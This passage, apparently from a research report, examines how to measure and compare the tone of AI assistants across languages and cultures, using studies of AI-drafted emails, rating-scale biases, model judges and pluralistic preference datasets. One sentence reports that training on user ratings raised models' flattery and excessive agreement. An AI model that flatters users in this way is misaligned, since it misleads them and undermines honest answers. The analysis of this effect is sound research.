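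The practical effect would be the same, however, since the Japanese boss would still receive an unusually blunt email. The experiment may overstate how often this happens, because the researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most in style. The participants also had no real boss to offend, although a message asked whether they were sure they wanted to send the email. Everyone wrote the email without AI first, so some may have put less effort into the later ones. Tiredness could make people accept more of a draft, but it wouldn't by itself push their style in opposite directions.

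The drafts are also more evidence that models adjust their style to the language. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. GPT-5.5 was the least indirect in both languages, so a Japanese employee's emails could become blunter or softer depending on which assistant the company buys. Comparing the counts across languages is somewhat risky because Japanese and English mark politeness differently, but comparing the models within one language avoids that problem.

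Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions and Americans 19 per cent. If such effects persist outside experiments, researchers will find it harder to study politeness from recent emails. An apology in a Japanese email from 2026 might reflect a Japanese norm, a model's approximation of that norm, or a compromise between the writer's own wording and the model's. Readers' expectations may also change if enough of the emails they receive began as AI drafts.

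### When GPT-4o disappeared

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. Some users protested on social media that they had lost a friend. Their posts are among the few records of how people react to an assistant's character after long use.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90 per cent of them from X. He classed a post as showing attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a person, such as a trusted partner, or gave it a personality and expressed feelings about losing it. By this standard, 58 Japanese posts (78 per cent) and 29 English posts (38 per cent) showed attachment. English posts more often contained insults, criticism of the company, or jokes and memes that fit none of his categories.

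A gap of 40 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance in random samples of this size, but these samples were not random. They contain only people who posted about GPT-4o within two days and whose posts included search terms such as "4o". People who barely noticed the change had little reason to post.

The percentages also depend on who else was posting. Suppose 100 attached users post about the change in each of two equally large countries, along with 28 other people in the first and 163 in the second, most of them making jokes. Attachment would appear in 78 per cent of posts in the first country and 38 per cent in the second, although the number of attached users is the same. The difference in Naito's figures could therefore arise because English speakers joke more about AI in public, rather than because fewer of them miss it.

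The coding adds further doubt. Naito and GPT-5 each sorted the posts into six categories, and they disagreed about 27 of the 150. Naito reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but that is the share of posts on which they agreed, without kappa's correction for chance. Given how common each category was, the corrected score would be about 0.70, which is respectable but lower. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which would tend to widen the gap because, as he notes, posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

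Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people see themselves more in terms of their relationships. He didn't measure how the people who posted see themselves, and the English posts could have come from almost any country. GPT-4o may also have been warmer in Japanese than in English, or GPT-5 may have been a bigger change for Japanese users. In either case, Japanese users would have lost more, and their posts would be sadder even if they felt the same about machines as everyone else. Naito acknowledges that the posts are a selective sample and that language is not the same as geography, but his conclusion that the threshold for attachment differs between cultures is still much stronger than the data support.

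A larger study of the protest covers only English posts, so it cannot settle the matter. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent said people depended on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few very active people could strongly influence the percentages.

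The measured rate of attachment also depends on which posts are counted. Lai found attachment in 27 per cent of English posts using a hashtag to save GPT-4o, while Naito found it in 38 per cent of English posts that merely mentioned the model, although the hashtag users might be expected to be more attached. Part of the reason may be that only 611 of Lai's posts fit any of the study's ten categories. Among those 611, about 66 per cent expressed attachment, which is not far from Naito's figure for Japanese.

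Lai's quotations show what users missed better than the percentages do. Some complained that GPT-5 was less creative or disrupted their work. Others objected to its manner, and one who didn't care whether the new model was smarter wrote that "a lot of smart people are assholes." Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. A sad post about GPT-4o can be about its warmth, its usefulness or the way OpenAI withdrew it, and people in different countries may weigh these differently.

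OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, which made a better comparison possible. The company could calculate what share of GPT-4o's regular users in each country switched back to it. That figure would include people who never post on social media, and it wouldn't depend on how many others were making jokes. To interpret it, researchers would also need replies from both models in each language, so that native speakers could judge how much the assistant had changed for them.

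## Whether tone ratings can be compared across countries

Showing identical replies to people in two countries rules out differences in the replies themselves, but raters still have to turn an impression into a number. Suppose a reply averages 4 out of 7 for warmth in Osaka and 5 in Chicago. The reply may feel colder to people in Osaka, or both groups may feel the same warmth but differ in how they use the scale, what they compare the reply with, or what the word for "warm" means in their language.

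### Habits with rating scales

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale the same way regardless of the question. Some people agree with most statements, while others favour the middle of the scale or its ends. *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight such habits, which can change a group's average rating, the spread of its ratings, or both.

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, looked for these habits in 5,162 secondary-school students. The table shows how many times, on average, a student chose the midpoint or either end in 57 questions with seven-point scales.

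| Students in | Midpoint | Either end |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taiwan | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 11.7 | 15.0 |

The East Asian students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did. The Americans chose extreme answers more often than the other groups, while the Canadians chose them about as often as the Japanese students did.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these habits distorted comparisons by merging the seven points into three (low, middle and high), and then also dropping the midpoint answers. Japanese and American averages had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions, and they still differed on 46 after the first change and 47 after the second. But the number of significant differences between Canada and the United States fell from 27 to 16. Some of that drop may come from the information lost by merging points.

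Most of the gaps between East Asian and North American students were between half a point and a full point, or about 8 to 17 per cent of the scale's range. That is too large for a modest difference in rating habits to explain. Such a difference could more easily explain smaller gaps, and gaps in tone ratings may well be small. In D3CODE, the dataset of offensive comments, a country typically differed from the overall average by about 6 per cent of the scale's range.

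*Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that which kind of person is most inclined to agree with everything depends on the format of the questions, so a developer can't measure a country's response habits once and subtract them from every later survey.

### What raters compare a reply with

People also judge things against what they are used to. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect and illustrate it with height. A man of 175 cm will feel slightly tall in a country where men average 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm will feel slightly short where they average 183 cm. If both rate their height from "short" to "tall", the shorter man may give the higher rating.

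The researchers tested the idea on 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Specialists on Japan had agreed that Canadians should score higher on independence and Japanese people on interdependence, which covers ties and duties to others. On an ordinary questionnaire, the Canadians scored higher on independence, but the Japanese did not score higher on interdependence. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, both expected differences appeared clearly. The expected pattern accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in these answers, against 3 per cent on the ordinary questionnaire. When participants compared themselves with people from their own country, the Canadians scored higher on interdependence than the Japanese.

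Participants who compare themselves with foreigners may only be repeating stereotypes. Heine and colleagues therefore reanalysed questionnaires that had not mentioned any comparison. Within Canada, students of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than students of Asian descent, as expected, although the differences were small. Canadians scored higher than Japanese participants on both measures. This pattern fits the theory, because students in the same country share much of their reference group.

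*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes that the problem is serious. In three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated their own social and economic position higher. If people compared themselves only with their neighbours, national wealth should have made no difference. But the result doesn't rule out a weaker effect that only narrows the gap between countries. People also probably know much less about how warmly strangers or chatbots talk in other countries than about how rich those countries are.

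The reference-group effect can be useful information about an assistant rather than a fault in the data. Suppose shop staff in one country chat with every customer, so people there find a reply distant that people elsewhere find friendly. Their low rating is a poor measure of the wording, but it accurately reflects how the reply feels to them, which may be what the developer wants to know. The standard people use can also change over time. If a very flattering chatbot becomes popular in a country, ratings of every other assistant there could fall even if the replies stay the same.

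### Translating "warm", "harsh" and "polite"

*War or Peace?* reports a study in which American, Chinese and Japanese participants rated the people of all three countries on warmth, using the words "likeable", "friendly" and "nice". If the words measure one trait, people who give a high rating on one should also give high ratings on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.84 and 0.90 in the American sample and between 0.81 and 0.89 in the Chinese sample. In the Japanese sample it ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and was lowest when Japanese participants rated Japanese people. The translated words may be less closely related in Japanese, but alpha would also be lower if participants mostly agreed about their compatriots.

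Warmth was also harder to separate from competence in some countries, with correlations between the two of 0.51 to 0.58 in the Chinese sample and 0.24 to 0.33 in the Japanese one. Chinese participants may see the two traits as more closely connected, but a habit of agreeing with anything positive would produce the same pattern.

A dictionary translation can also bring in another meaning. The Japanese word *kibishii* is a natural translation of "harsh", but it also means "strict" and can describe a good teacher. *Teinei* usually translates as "polite", but it can also mean "careful" or "thorough". Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, counted *teinei* as a sign of good personal relations when they sorted comments about emails. In English, a letter from a bank can be polite and still cold. Japanese and English speakers who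 both rate an assistant 6 for politeness may therefore be praising different qualities.

### Intercepts and loadings

A simple model brings these problems together:

rating = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here the trait is the warmth a rater perceives. The intercept is the rating the group would give if it perceived no warmth, and the loading is how much the rating rises with each unit of perceived warmth. Error is everything else, such as a slip of the finger. A habit of agreeing raises the intercept, and a preference for the middle of the scale lowers the loading.

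The table applies the model, with zero error, to the blunt and cushioned replies about the coffee subscription. Readers in all three invented countries perceive the same warmth, 2 units in the blunt reply and 4 in the cushioned one.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Blunt reply | Cushioned reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

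Countries A and B differ only in their intercepts. Raters in Country B score both replies as warmer than raters in Country A do, but they don't actually find them warmer. The gap between the replies is 2 points in both countries, so comparing the gaps would give the right answer.

Country C has a lower loading, so its raw ratings wrongly suggest that cushioning has half as much effect there as in country A. Its rating for the blunt reply matches country A's by coincidence, although readers in the two countries perceive the reply's warmth differently. Country C's raw ratings show only that the cushioned reply is the warmer of the two.

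Measurement invariance means that the statistical model has the same intercepts and loadings in every group. Partial invariance, where only some of them are equal, is still useful, as the next table shows.

| Equal across countries | Order within a country | Gaps between replies | Raw averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Valid | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Loading only | Valid | Comparable | Not comparable |
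| Loading and intercept | Valid | Comparable | Comparable |

Even the ranking of two replies within a country is valid only if raters treat both replies alike. If one Japanese translation has a ruder verb ending than the other, the ratings will partly measure the translation. Gaps between ratings can also shrink at the top of the scale. A reply with 6 units of warmth would need a rating of 8 in country B, but a seven-point scale stops at 7.

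Anthis and colleagues had participants in four countries rate the same simulated chatbot conversations in English, and the results look like the case of countries A and B. Nigerians found the chatbots more likeable than Americans did, and both Nigerians and Indians trusted them more, but the effect of companionship behaviour did not differ significantly between countries. Nigerian participants may have a higher intercept, or they may actually like chatbots more. The average effect of the behaviour on likeability was only 0.04 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference in that effect between countries.

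### Testing whether a scale works in two countries

Researchers need several questions about the same trait, because with only one question about warmth they cannot tell a high intercept from a high level of perceived warmth. With several, they can fit the model separately in each country, then require the loadings to be equal across countries and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. If it doesn't, they require the intercepts to be equal too and check again.

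Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, used this method on a 22-question scale of trust in AI, with 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The scale includes a question about whether there is "a lot of warmth" in the person's relationship with the AI. The loadings passed the test, but some of the intercepts did not, so the researchers let those intercepts differ between countries and kept the others equal. This allows a comparison of average trust, provided the remaining questions work the same way in both countries.

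The test can detect a question that works differently from the rest, but not a habit of answering that affects all of them equally. If people in one country add a point to every answer, and all the questions have similar loadings, the intercepts rise together and the extra point shows up in the results as higher trust.

### Remedies and their costs

Asking raters which of two replies is warmer removes the effect of any habit that influences both ratings equally. It is probably the best method for a developer who only has to choose between the two. But it doesn't show whether either reply is good enough, and the size of the majority is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. If 80 per cent of attentive raters in both countries prefer the cushioned reply, but a quarter of all raters in one country choose at random, its share there drops to 72.5 per cent.

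People still use a reference group when the answer format is simpler. According to *How are personality judgments made*, participants judged people's traits relative to the surrounding group whether they used a seven-point scale, divided up 990 points or chose between two answers. However, asking people to choose between two replies gives everyone the same thing to compare.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions that everyone rates along with the real target. Suppose one person rates the warmth of three described advisers as 2, 4 and 6, and the assistant's warmth as 5. Another rates the same advisers 1, 3 and 5, and the assistant 4. Both place the assistant between the second and third advisers, so the difference between their ratings disappears when each is read relative to the vignettes.

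The method assumes that everyone perceives the vignettes in the same way and that each person rates them by the same standard they use for the assistant. The first assumption is doubtful for tone. An adviser who asks about a client's family may seem warm in one country and nosy in another, so a vignette about that adviser would not be a common reference point. Vignettes about simple acts that leave little room for interpretation would be safer, but they may be too crude to help with subtle differences in wording. Using vignettes also makes the survey longer.

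Shared reference replies are a cheaper version of the same idea. A developer includes a few fixed replies in every survey and reports how much warmer or colder raters find a new reply than the fixed ones. This comparison cancels differences in intercepts but not in loadings. The fixed replies also show whether a panel has become stricter over time, because their scores would fall too. Across languages, the developer still has to translate the fixed replies without changing their tone.

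In back-translation, one translator puts the questionnaire into the new language and another translates it back for comparison with the original. This catches mistakes but can miss differences in connotation, since *kibishii* could come back as "harsh" and match the original exactly. Cognitive interviews, in which people explain in their own words what a question means to them, are more likely to reveal that *kibishii* sounds like praise. However, they need skilled staff in every language and usually cover few people.

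Careful preparation helps but cannot guarantee equal intercepts. Sun and colleagues used translation in both directions, interviews and pretests, but some intercepts still differed. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* reports a better result for a questionnaire about access to water. The researchers combined cognitive interviews with surveys of 4,928 people in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda, and a model with equal loadings and intercepts fitted acceptably. Problems with water are more concrete than warmth, so a scale for tone may not do as well.

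Researchers can also record what people do instead of using rating scales. Psychologists have long been puzzled by how countries rank on self-reported conscientiousness. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared these self-reports with behavioural and demographic measures of conscientiousness. Those measures correlated strongly with people's beliefs about each nation's character, but not with how people rated themselves or those they knew. The paper attributes this to the reference-group effect in particular, while *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* examines whether a preference for extreme answers contributes.

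Measures of behaviour need adjusting too. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* measured the length of users' messages in tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. Because models divide languages differently, each user's average was scored from 0 to 1, between the shortest and longest averages in that person's country. If those averages are 0 and 40 tokens, a user who averages 20 scores 0.5, but if one person averages 200, the same user scores only 0.1. The adjustment also removes the overall difference between countries, so researchers can use the scores to compare the effects of two chatbot designs but not the levels of engagement.

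The most natural behavioural measure for an assistant is whether people keep using it. But continued use depends on price, usefulness and the alternatives as well as tone, so a person may return every day to an assistant they find rude.

### Model judges in place of native speakers

Model judges are cheap and can read many languages, but they can have response styles of their own and may respond to different features of a reply than native speakers do.

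In *SPLIT*, Chorna (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 500 messages about problems such as panic and loneliness, then had three other models answer each one in English and Ukrainian. A jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored all 3,000 replies from 1 to 5, and one native Ukrainian speaker scored 300 of them. The correlation between the speaker's scores and the jury's was 0.20 for empathy and 0.15 for natural language. For cultural grounding, meaning how well a reply suited the user's language and background, it was -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

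The table shows how much each model's average score for cultural grounding changed from English to Ukrainian.

| Model that wrote the replies | Native speaker | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -1.20 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -1.10 | +0.58 |

The jury thought all three models suited the user better in Ukrainian, while the speaker thought two of them became much worse. The jury may have counted the use of Ukrainian itself as cultural grounding. A developer who relied on the jury would have had no warning about the two weaker models before launching them in Ukraine.

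The correlations are less informative than the table, because Chorna calculated them for both languages together. The speaker's scores were mostly lower in Ukrainian and the jury's were higher, which reduces the overall correlation even if the two agreed about which Ukrainian replies were best. There was also only one human rater, so we don't know how well a second Ukrainian speaker would have agreed with the first. If two speakers' empathy scores correlated at only 0.3, the jury's 0.20 would be fairly good by comparison.

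The study by Orita and colleagues has a much stronger human benchmark. It used emails written by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. Each of 1,536 native Japanese raters read one email and judged its writer on five-point scales covering fluency, status (such as intelligence) and solidarity. Solidarity is close to warmth and combined "approachable", "trustworthy" and "considerate". Six models rated the emails on the same scales.

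The human raters, who were native speakers, marked learners down by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status and 0.49 for solidarity. All six models also marked learners down on all three, but they all understated the gap in solidarity. The closest was PLaMo Prime 2.1, a model specialised in Japanese, with a gap of 0.38.

The models used a narrower range of scores than people did, which would shrink every gap. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 had a slightly larger gap than the human raters for status (0.62), while its gap for solidarity works out at only about 0.22. Its ratings seem not to reflect something specific about how the emails affected people's feelings towards the writer. The study compared average gaps, so it also doesn't show whether the models and the human raters agreed about individual emails.

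The results concern learners' emails and may not apply to an assistant's fluent replies. Still, solidarity is the part of the test closest to tone, and the models did worst on it compared with people. The politeness classifier also rated replies as polite when they broke the rules of taarof, which is another reason not to trust a single automatic score.

Qualities less personal than tone can also be hard for model judges to rate. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared ratings by model judges with those of native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.46 for grammar and coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the language, which was too weak to distinguish from zero in the study's sample.

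### Why a jury of models doesn't solve the problem

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has one part that all the judges share and another part of its own, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The typical error of an average over n judges is then:

√(0.6² + 0.6²/n)

This gives a typical error of 0.85 points for one judge, 0.69 for three and 0.60 for a hundred. Adding judges averages out their individual errors but leaves the error they share. If the individual errors were tiny, the judges would agree almost perfectly and still typically be wrong by 0.6 points.

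Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from overlapping collections of text in which English is heavily represented. In the Japanese study, for example, all six models gave different ratings to learners with different first languages, such as Korean and French, on at least two of the three scales. The human raters showed no significant difference on any. The human ratings were noisier, so a small difference may have gone undetected, but the models' agreement with one another did not prove that Japanese readers would agree with them. The same caution applies to Anthropic's use of Claude to label Claude's replies in 20 languages. Confirming the labels with a second model would add little unless native speakers had checked them too.

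Translating everything into English before judging it doesn't avoid the problem. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, did this with models' replies in 30 languages, then used English classifiers to detect three signs of empathy, such as an expression of warmth or compassion. The method is inexpensive, but it assumes that translation preserves tone. The researchers tested their system by translating English replies into ten other languages and back, and the replies kept most of their information, with scores from 0.86 to 0.94. But that test concerned facts, and a translation can preserve every fact in a reply while making it colder.

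Gupta and colleagues also counted a reply as consistent only if it showed the same signs of empathy as the English one. This suits their aim of measuring consistency. But if the same rule were used to measure quality, a Japanese reply would score lower for being more restrained than the English one, even if Japanese readers preferred the restraint.

A better test of a model judge would have several native speakers rate each reply, and would analyse each language separately. Researchers could split the speakers at random into two groups and measure how closely their average ratings for each reply match. If the judge's scores matched one group's averages about as well as the other group's did, the judge could reasonably replace a panel the size of one group for similar texts. Orita and colleagues already have most of the data for such a test in Japanese, with an average of 4.4 human ratings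 per email.

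## Collecting and combining judgements from many publics

Even with good translations and a scale that works the same way everywhere, raters will disagree about which tone is best. Developers usually average the ratings when they train a model, which hides the disagreement. Pluralistic evaluation keeps each group's judgements visible, so a developer can see who would lose from a choice before making it.

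### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could reflect people's differing views. The first is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. This suits a question about tax policy, but it fits tone badly, because even a reply that lists the options has to be written in some tone. An assistant could give its advice about the coffee subscription twice, once bluntly and once gently, but a user who finds the blunt version hurtful would still have read it. The approach works better when someone asks for a draft, such as an email to a boss, and can choose between several versions.

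A steerable model takes on a particular perspective or manner when told to, so a user or developer can ask for bluntness and get it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes, so "be blunt" is a safer instruction than "write for a Dutch reader". Steering also does not settle how the assistant should sound to the many people who never give it an instruction.

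The third form, distributional pluralism, means the model gives each answer as often as a given population would. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer cushioned replies and 30 per cent prefer blunt ones. If the assistant cushions a random 70 per cent of its replies, its tone will suit the reader only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cushioning every reply would suit the reader 70 per cent of the time, and the assistant wouldn't seem moody from switching between tones.

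Distributional pluralism is more useful for a model judge, which could predict that 30 per cent of readers will find a reply harsh instead of giving a single verdict. But the training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to make it worse at matching the spread of human answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in Japan, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.33 before that training and 0.51 after it. Almost all the other models they tested, which are now old, also scored higher after the training.

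A survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), adds that developers should state whether the judgements that define success come from the whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. For example, developers could call an assistant steerable in 50 languages even though only Americans had checked whether its "blunt" setting was blunt.

### What PRISM offers

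Developers who want to learn from varied judgements need data that record who made each one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its participants first wrote the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. They then sent an opening message to chatbots, rated the replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model whose reply they liked best.

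The written answers are more useful for understanding tone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 22 per cent of participants asked for politeness and 23 per cent for friendliness, kindness or similar qualities. Some wanted the AI to avoid harsh language, condescension or slang. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned humanlike behaviour, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent rejected it. Averaging their views would produce a moderately humanlike assistant, which might please neither group.

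These percentages show what people thought to mention, so the 78 per cent who didn't ask for politeness may still object to rudeness. The percentages also depend on how researchers sort the answers, and two people who sorted them independently agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

PRISM's ratings are less informative about tone in different countries, because people rated their own conversations and about 99 per cent of the comparisons were in English. The models also had instructions to stay under 50 words, which left little room for softening language.

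*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can learn from such data. About two years later, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned and each talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. These were the ordinary model, one trained further on everybody's PRISM ratings, one whose further training also adapted it to that person's own ratings, and one given a description of the person in its prompt.

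On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on everybody's ratings 4.3 points above the ordinary one, and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Learning an individual's taste therefore added only about 1.5 points. The model with the description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, largely because its replies were shorter.

The small gain from personal training could mean that people mostly like the same things, or that the data were too limited to show how their tastes differ. The typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, and the replies they compared may have been too similar.

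As a side effect, the extra training also raised the models' scores for flattery and excessive agreement by about half a point, and for acting like a friend by 0.6 points, as judged by GPT-5.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. Recruiting raters from 75 countries evidently doesn't prevent the problem that OpenAI had with user feedback in April 2025.

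### Why similar replies hide preferences

People can only reveal a preference for a tone if the replies they choose between differ in tone. Developers usually create these replies by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness. Suppose an assistant writes a blunt reply one time in 20. A set of four independent replies will include at least one blunt one about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). In the other 81 per cent of sets, someone who likes bluntness has to choose between four cushioned replies, perhaps by picking the longest, and those choices don't distinguish them from someone who likes cushioning.

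*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens with values. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose between four replies to each. Three of the four replies differed in the values they expressed. For most prompts, these three ranged from traditional to secular or from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression, the two dimensions Saakyan and colleagues used to group countries.

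People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the English replies of 21 leading models were almost all secular and self-expressive. These replies matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people, counted as those who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59 per cent preferred replies that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model typically gave. They may still have liked the models' replies, since people can be happy with a reply that isn't their favourite.

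More randomness did not reliably produce more variety. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four replies included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised survival. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the two figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent, although the prompt didn't name any values. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

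To test whether the contrast helps training, they used each kind of reply to teach models a particular value, such as a traditional outlook. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled replies expressed the value hardly better than the originals, winning about half of the comparisons. Models fine-tuned on contrasting replies won roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Contrasting replies from a single model also worked much better than independent replies from 21 models. GPT-4o stood in for the human raters in this experiment and also judged the results. Real people's preferences are less consistent and would probably be harder to learn.

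The researchers used contrasting replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same text. Participants explained 44 per cent of their choices in their own words.

### Adapting the design to tone

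Community Alignment varied the values in its replies, not their tone. Its creators give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where one reply offers the support of the user's faith and another says that healing takes time. Both could be equally gentle, so choosing between them is weak evidence of the tone a person prefers.

A version for tone could vary directness and formality separately. The table shows four ways to criticise the forecast in the coffee subscription plan.

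| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The forecast has no support. You would run out of money in month seven." | "Nothing backs up that forecast. You'd be broke by month seven." |
| Cushioned | "The forecast may merit a second look, as funds could run short around month seven." | "Maybe give that forecast another look? Money could get a bit tight around month seven." |

If people in one country choose both formal versions and people in another choose both direct ones, the developer learns that the first group favours formality and the second favours directness. Comparing a "friendly" version with an "unfriendly" one would not show this. Writers in each language could work from shared notes on the content to avoid the problems of translation.

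The writers also need to match the lengths of the replies. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an opening reply by about 1.6. Cushioning adds words, so people could otherwise choose cushioned replies only because they are longer.

Replies written to contrast with each other can also be more extreme than anything a sensible assistant would write. Zhang and colleagues included a balanced reply in each set, and preferences in every country centred roughly on it. A tone study that offered only extreme replies could miss a moderate one that most people would prefer.

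Raters should ideally receive the criticism themselves, rather than watch as onlookers as they did in *CompanionSim*. Participants could bring their own plans, and a model could write the same criticism of each plan in four tones. A good start would be to repeat *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, which had only three raters per country, with as many raters as Community Alignment had.

### Combining ratings that disagree

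Suppose the study finds two groups of users with opposite tastes. Group 1 makes up 70 per cent of users and group 2 makes up 30 per cent. The table shows invented average ratings, from 1 to 5, for an assistant that softens its replies for everyone, one that is blunt with everyone, and one that gives each group the style it prefers.

| | Cushioned for all | Blunt for all | Each group's favourite |
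|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (70%) | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Group 2 (30%) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pooled mean | 3.78 | 3.72 | 4.14 |
| Worse-off group | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

A developer who has to choose one tone for everyone and wants the highest pooled mean would cushion replies. Maximising the pooled mean assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Cushioning adds 0.6 points for each person in group 1 and subtracts 1.2 for each person in group 2, so it has the higher mean only if group 1 makes up more than two-thirds of users. If group 1's true share were 65 per cent rather than 70, the blunt reply would have the higher mean. A majority vote would favour cushioning in either case, because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

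Choosing by the score of the worse-off group favours bluntness, because that group would get 3.6 instead of 2.8. This rule gives no weight to gains for the better-off group. The choice would be the same if group 2 were 1 per cent of users, so the result depends heavily on how users are divided into groups.

Sorensen and colleagues give a formula for rules between these two. With x and y as the scores of groups 1 and 2, it becomes:

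(0.7 × x^(1−a) + 0.3 × y^(1−a))^(1/(1−a))

The number a sets how much weight the rule gives to inequality. At 0, the result is the ordinary mean, and as a increases, the result approaches the lower of the two scores. At 1, the formula takes a special form, the geometric mean, and the two replies are practically tied at 3.72. At 2, the blunt reply leads by 3.71 to 3.65, so even a moderate weight on inequality is enough to change the decision.

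All these rules except the majority vote assume that the two groups' scores are comparable, but they are vulnerable to different errors. If group 2 rates everything a point too low, its true scores are 3.8 for the cushioned reply and 5.0 for the blunt one. The pooled mean still favours cushioning by 0.06 points, because both replies gain equally, but the worse-off rule now favours cushioning too, by 3.8 to 3.6. If group 2 instead avoids the ends of the scale, so that its gap of 1.2 points should really be 1.5, the pooled mean favours bluntness instead. The geometric mean also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the developer numbers it from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the blunt reply moves slightly ahead even though nobody's opinion has changed.

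Giving each group its favourite is best by either measure, but the developer has to know who belongs to which group. With these numbers, guessing each person's group would give a higher pooled mean than cushioning for everyone if the guesses were right more than about 54 per cent of the time in both groups. That is a low threshold, but the calculation leaves out any offence people take when an assistant guesses wrongly from their name or nationality.

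### Who gets counted

Since a few percentage points can change the result, developers have to decide whom the 70 and 30 per cent should represent. Weighting by current users can be circular. If an assistant's tone drives people away in one country, that country will have few users, and its preferences will count for little in the next version. Weighting by population avoids this, but it also counts people who may never use the assistant.

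Recruitment also limits whose judgements are collected. PRISM's participants skewed towards white and Western people, although its British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The survey by Zhang and colleagues was nationally representative in several respects, including education and region, but Indian participants read the replies in Hindi or English, which excluded people who read only another language, such as Tamil.

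A representative sample can still include too few people from a minority. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will have about 15 members. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as the anger ratings did in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the margin of error for the group's average is nearly 0.6 points. That is as large as group 1's preference for cushioning. The developer could recruit 200 members of the minority, which would cut the margin to about 0.15 points, and then give each of them less weight when calculating the national average.

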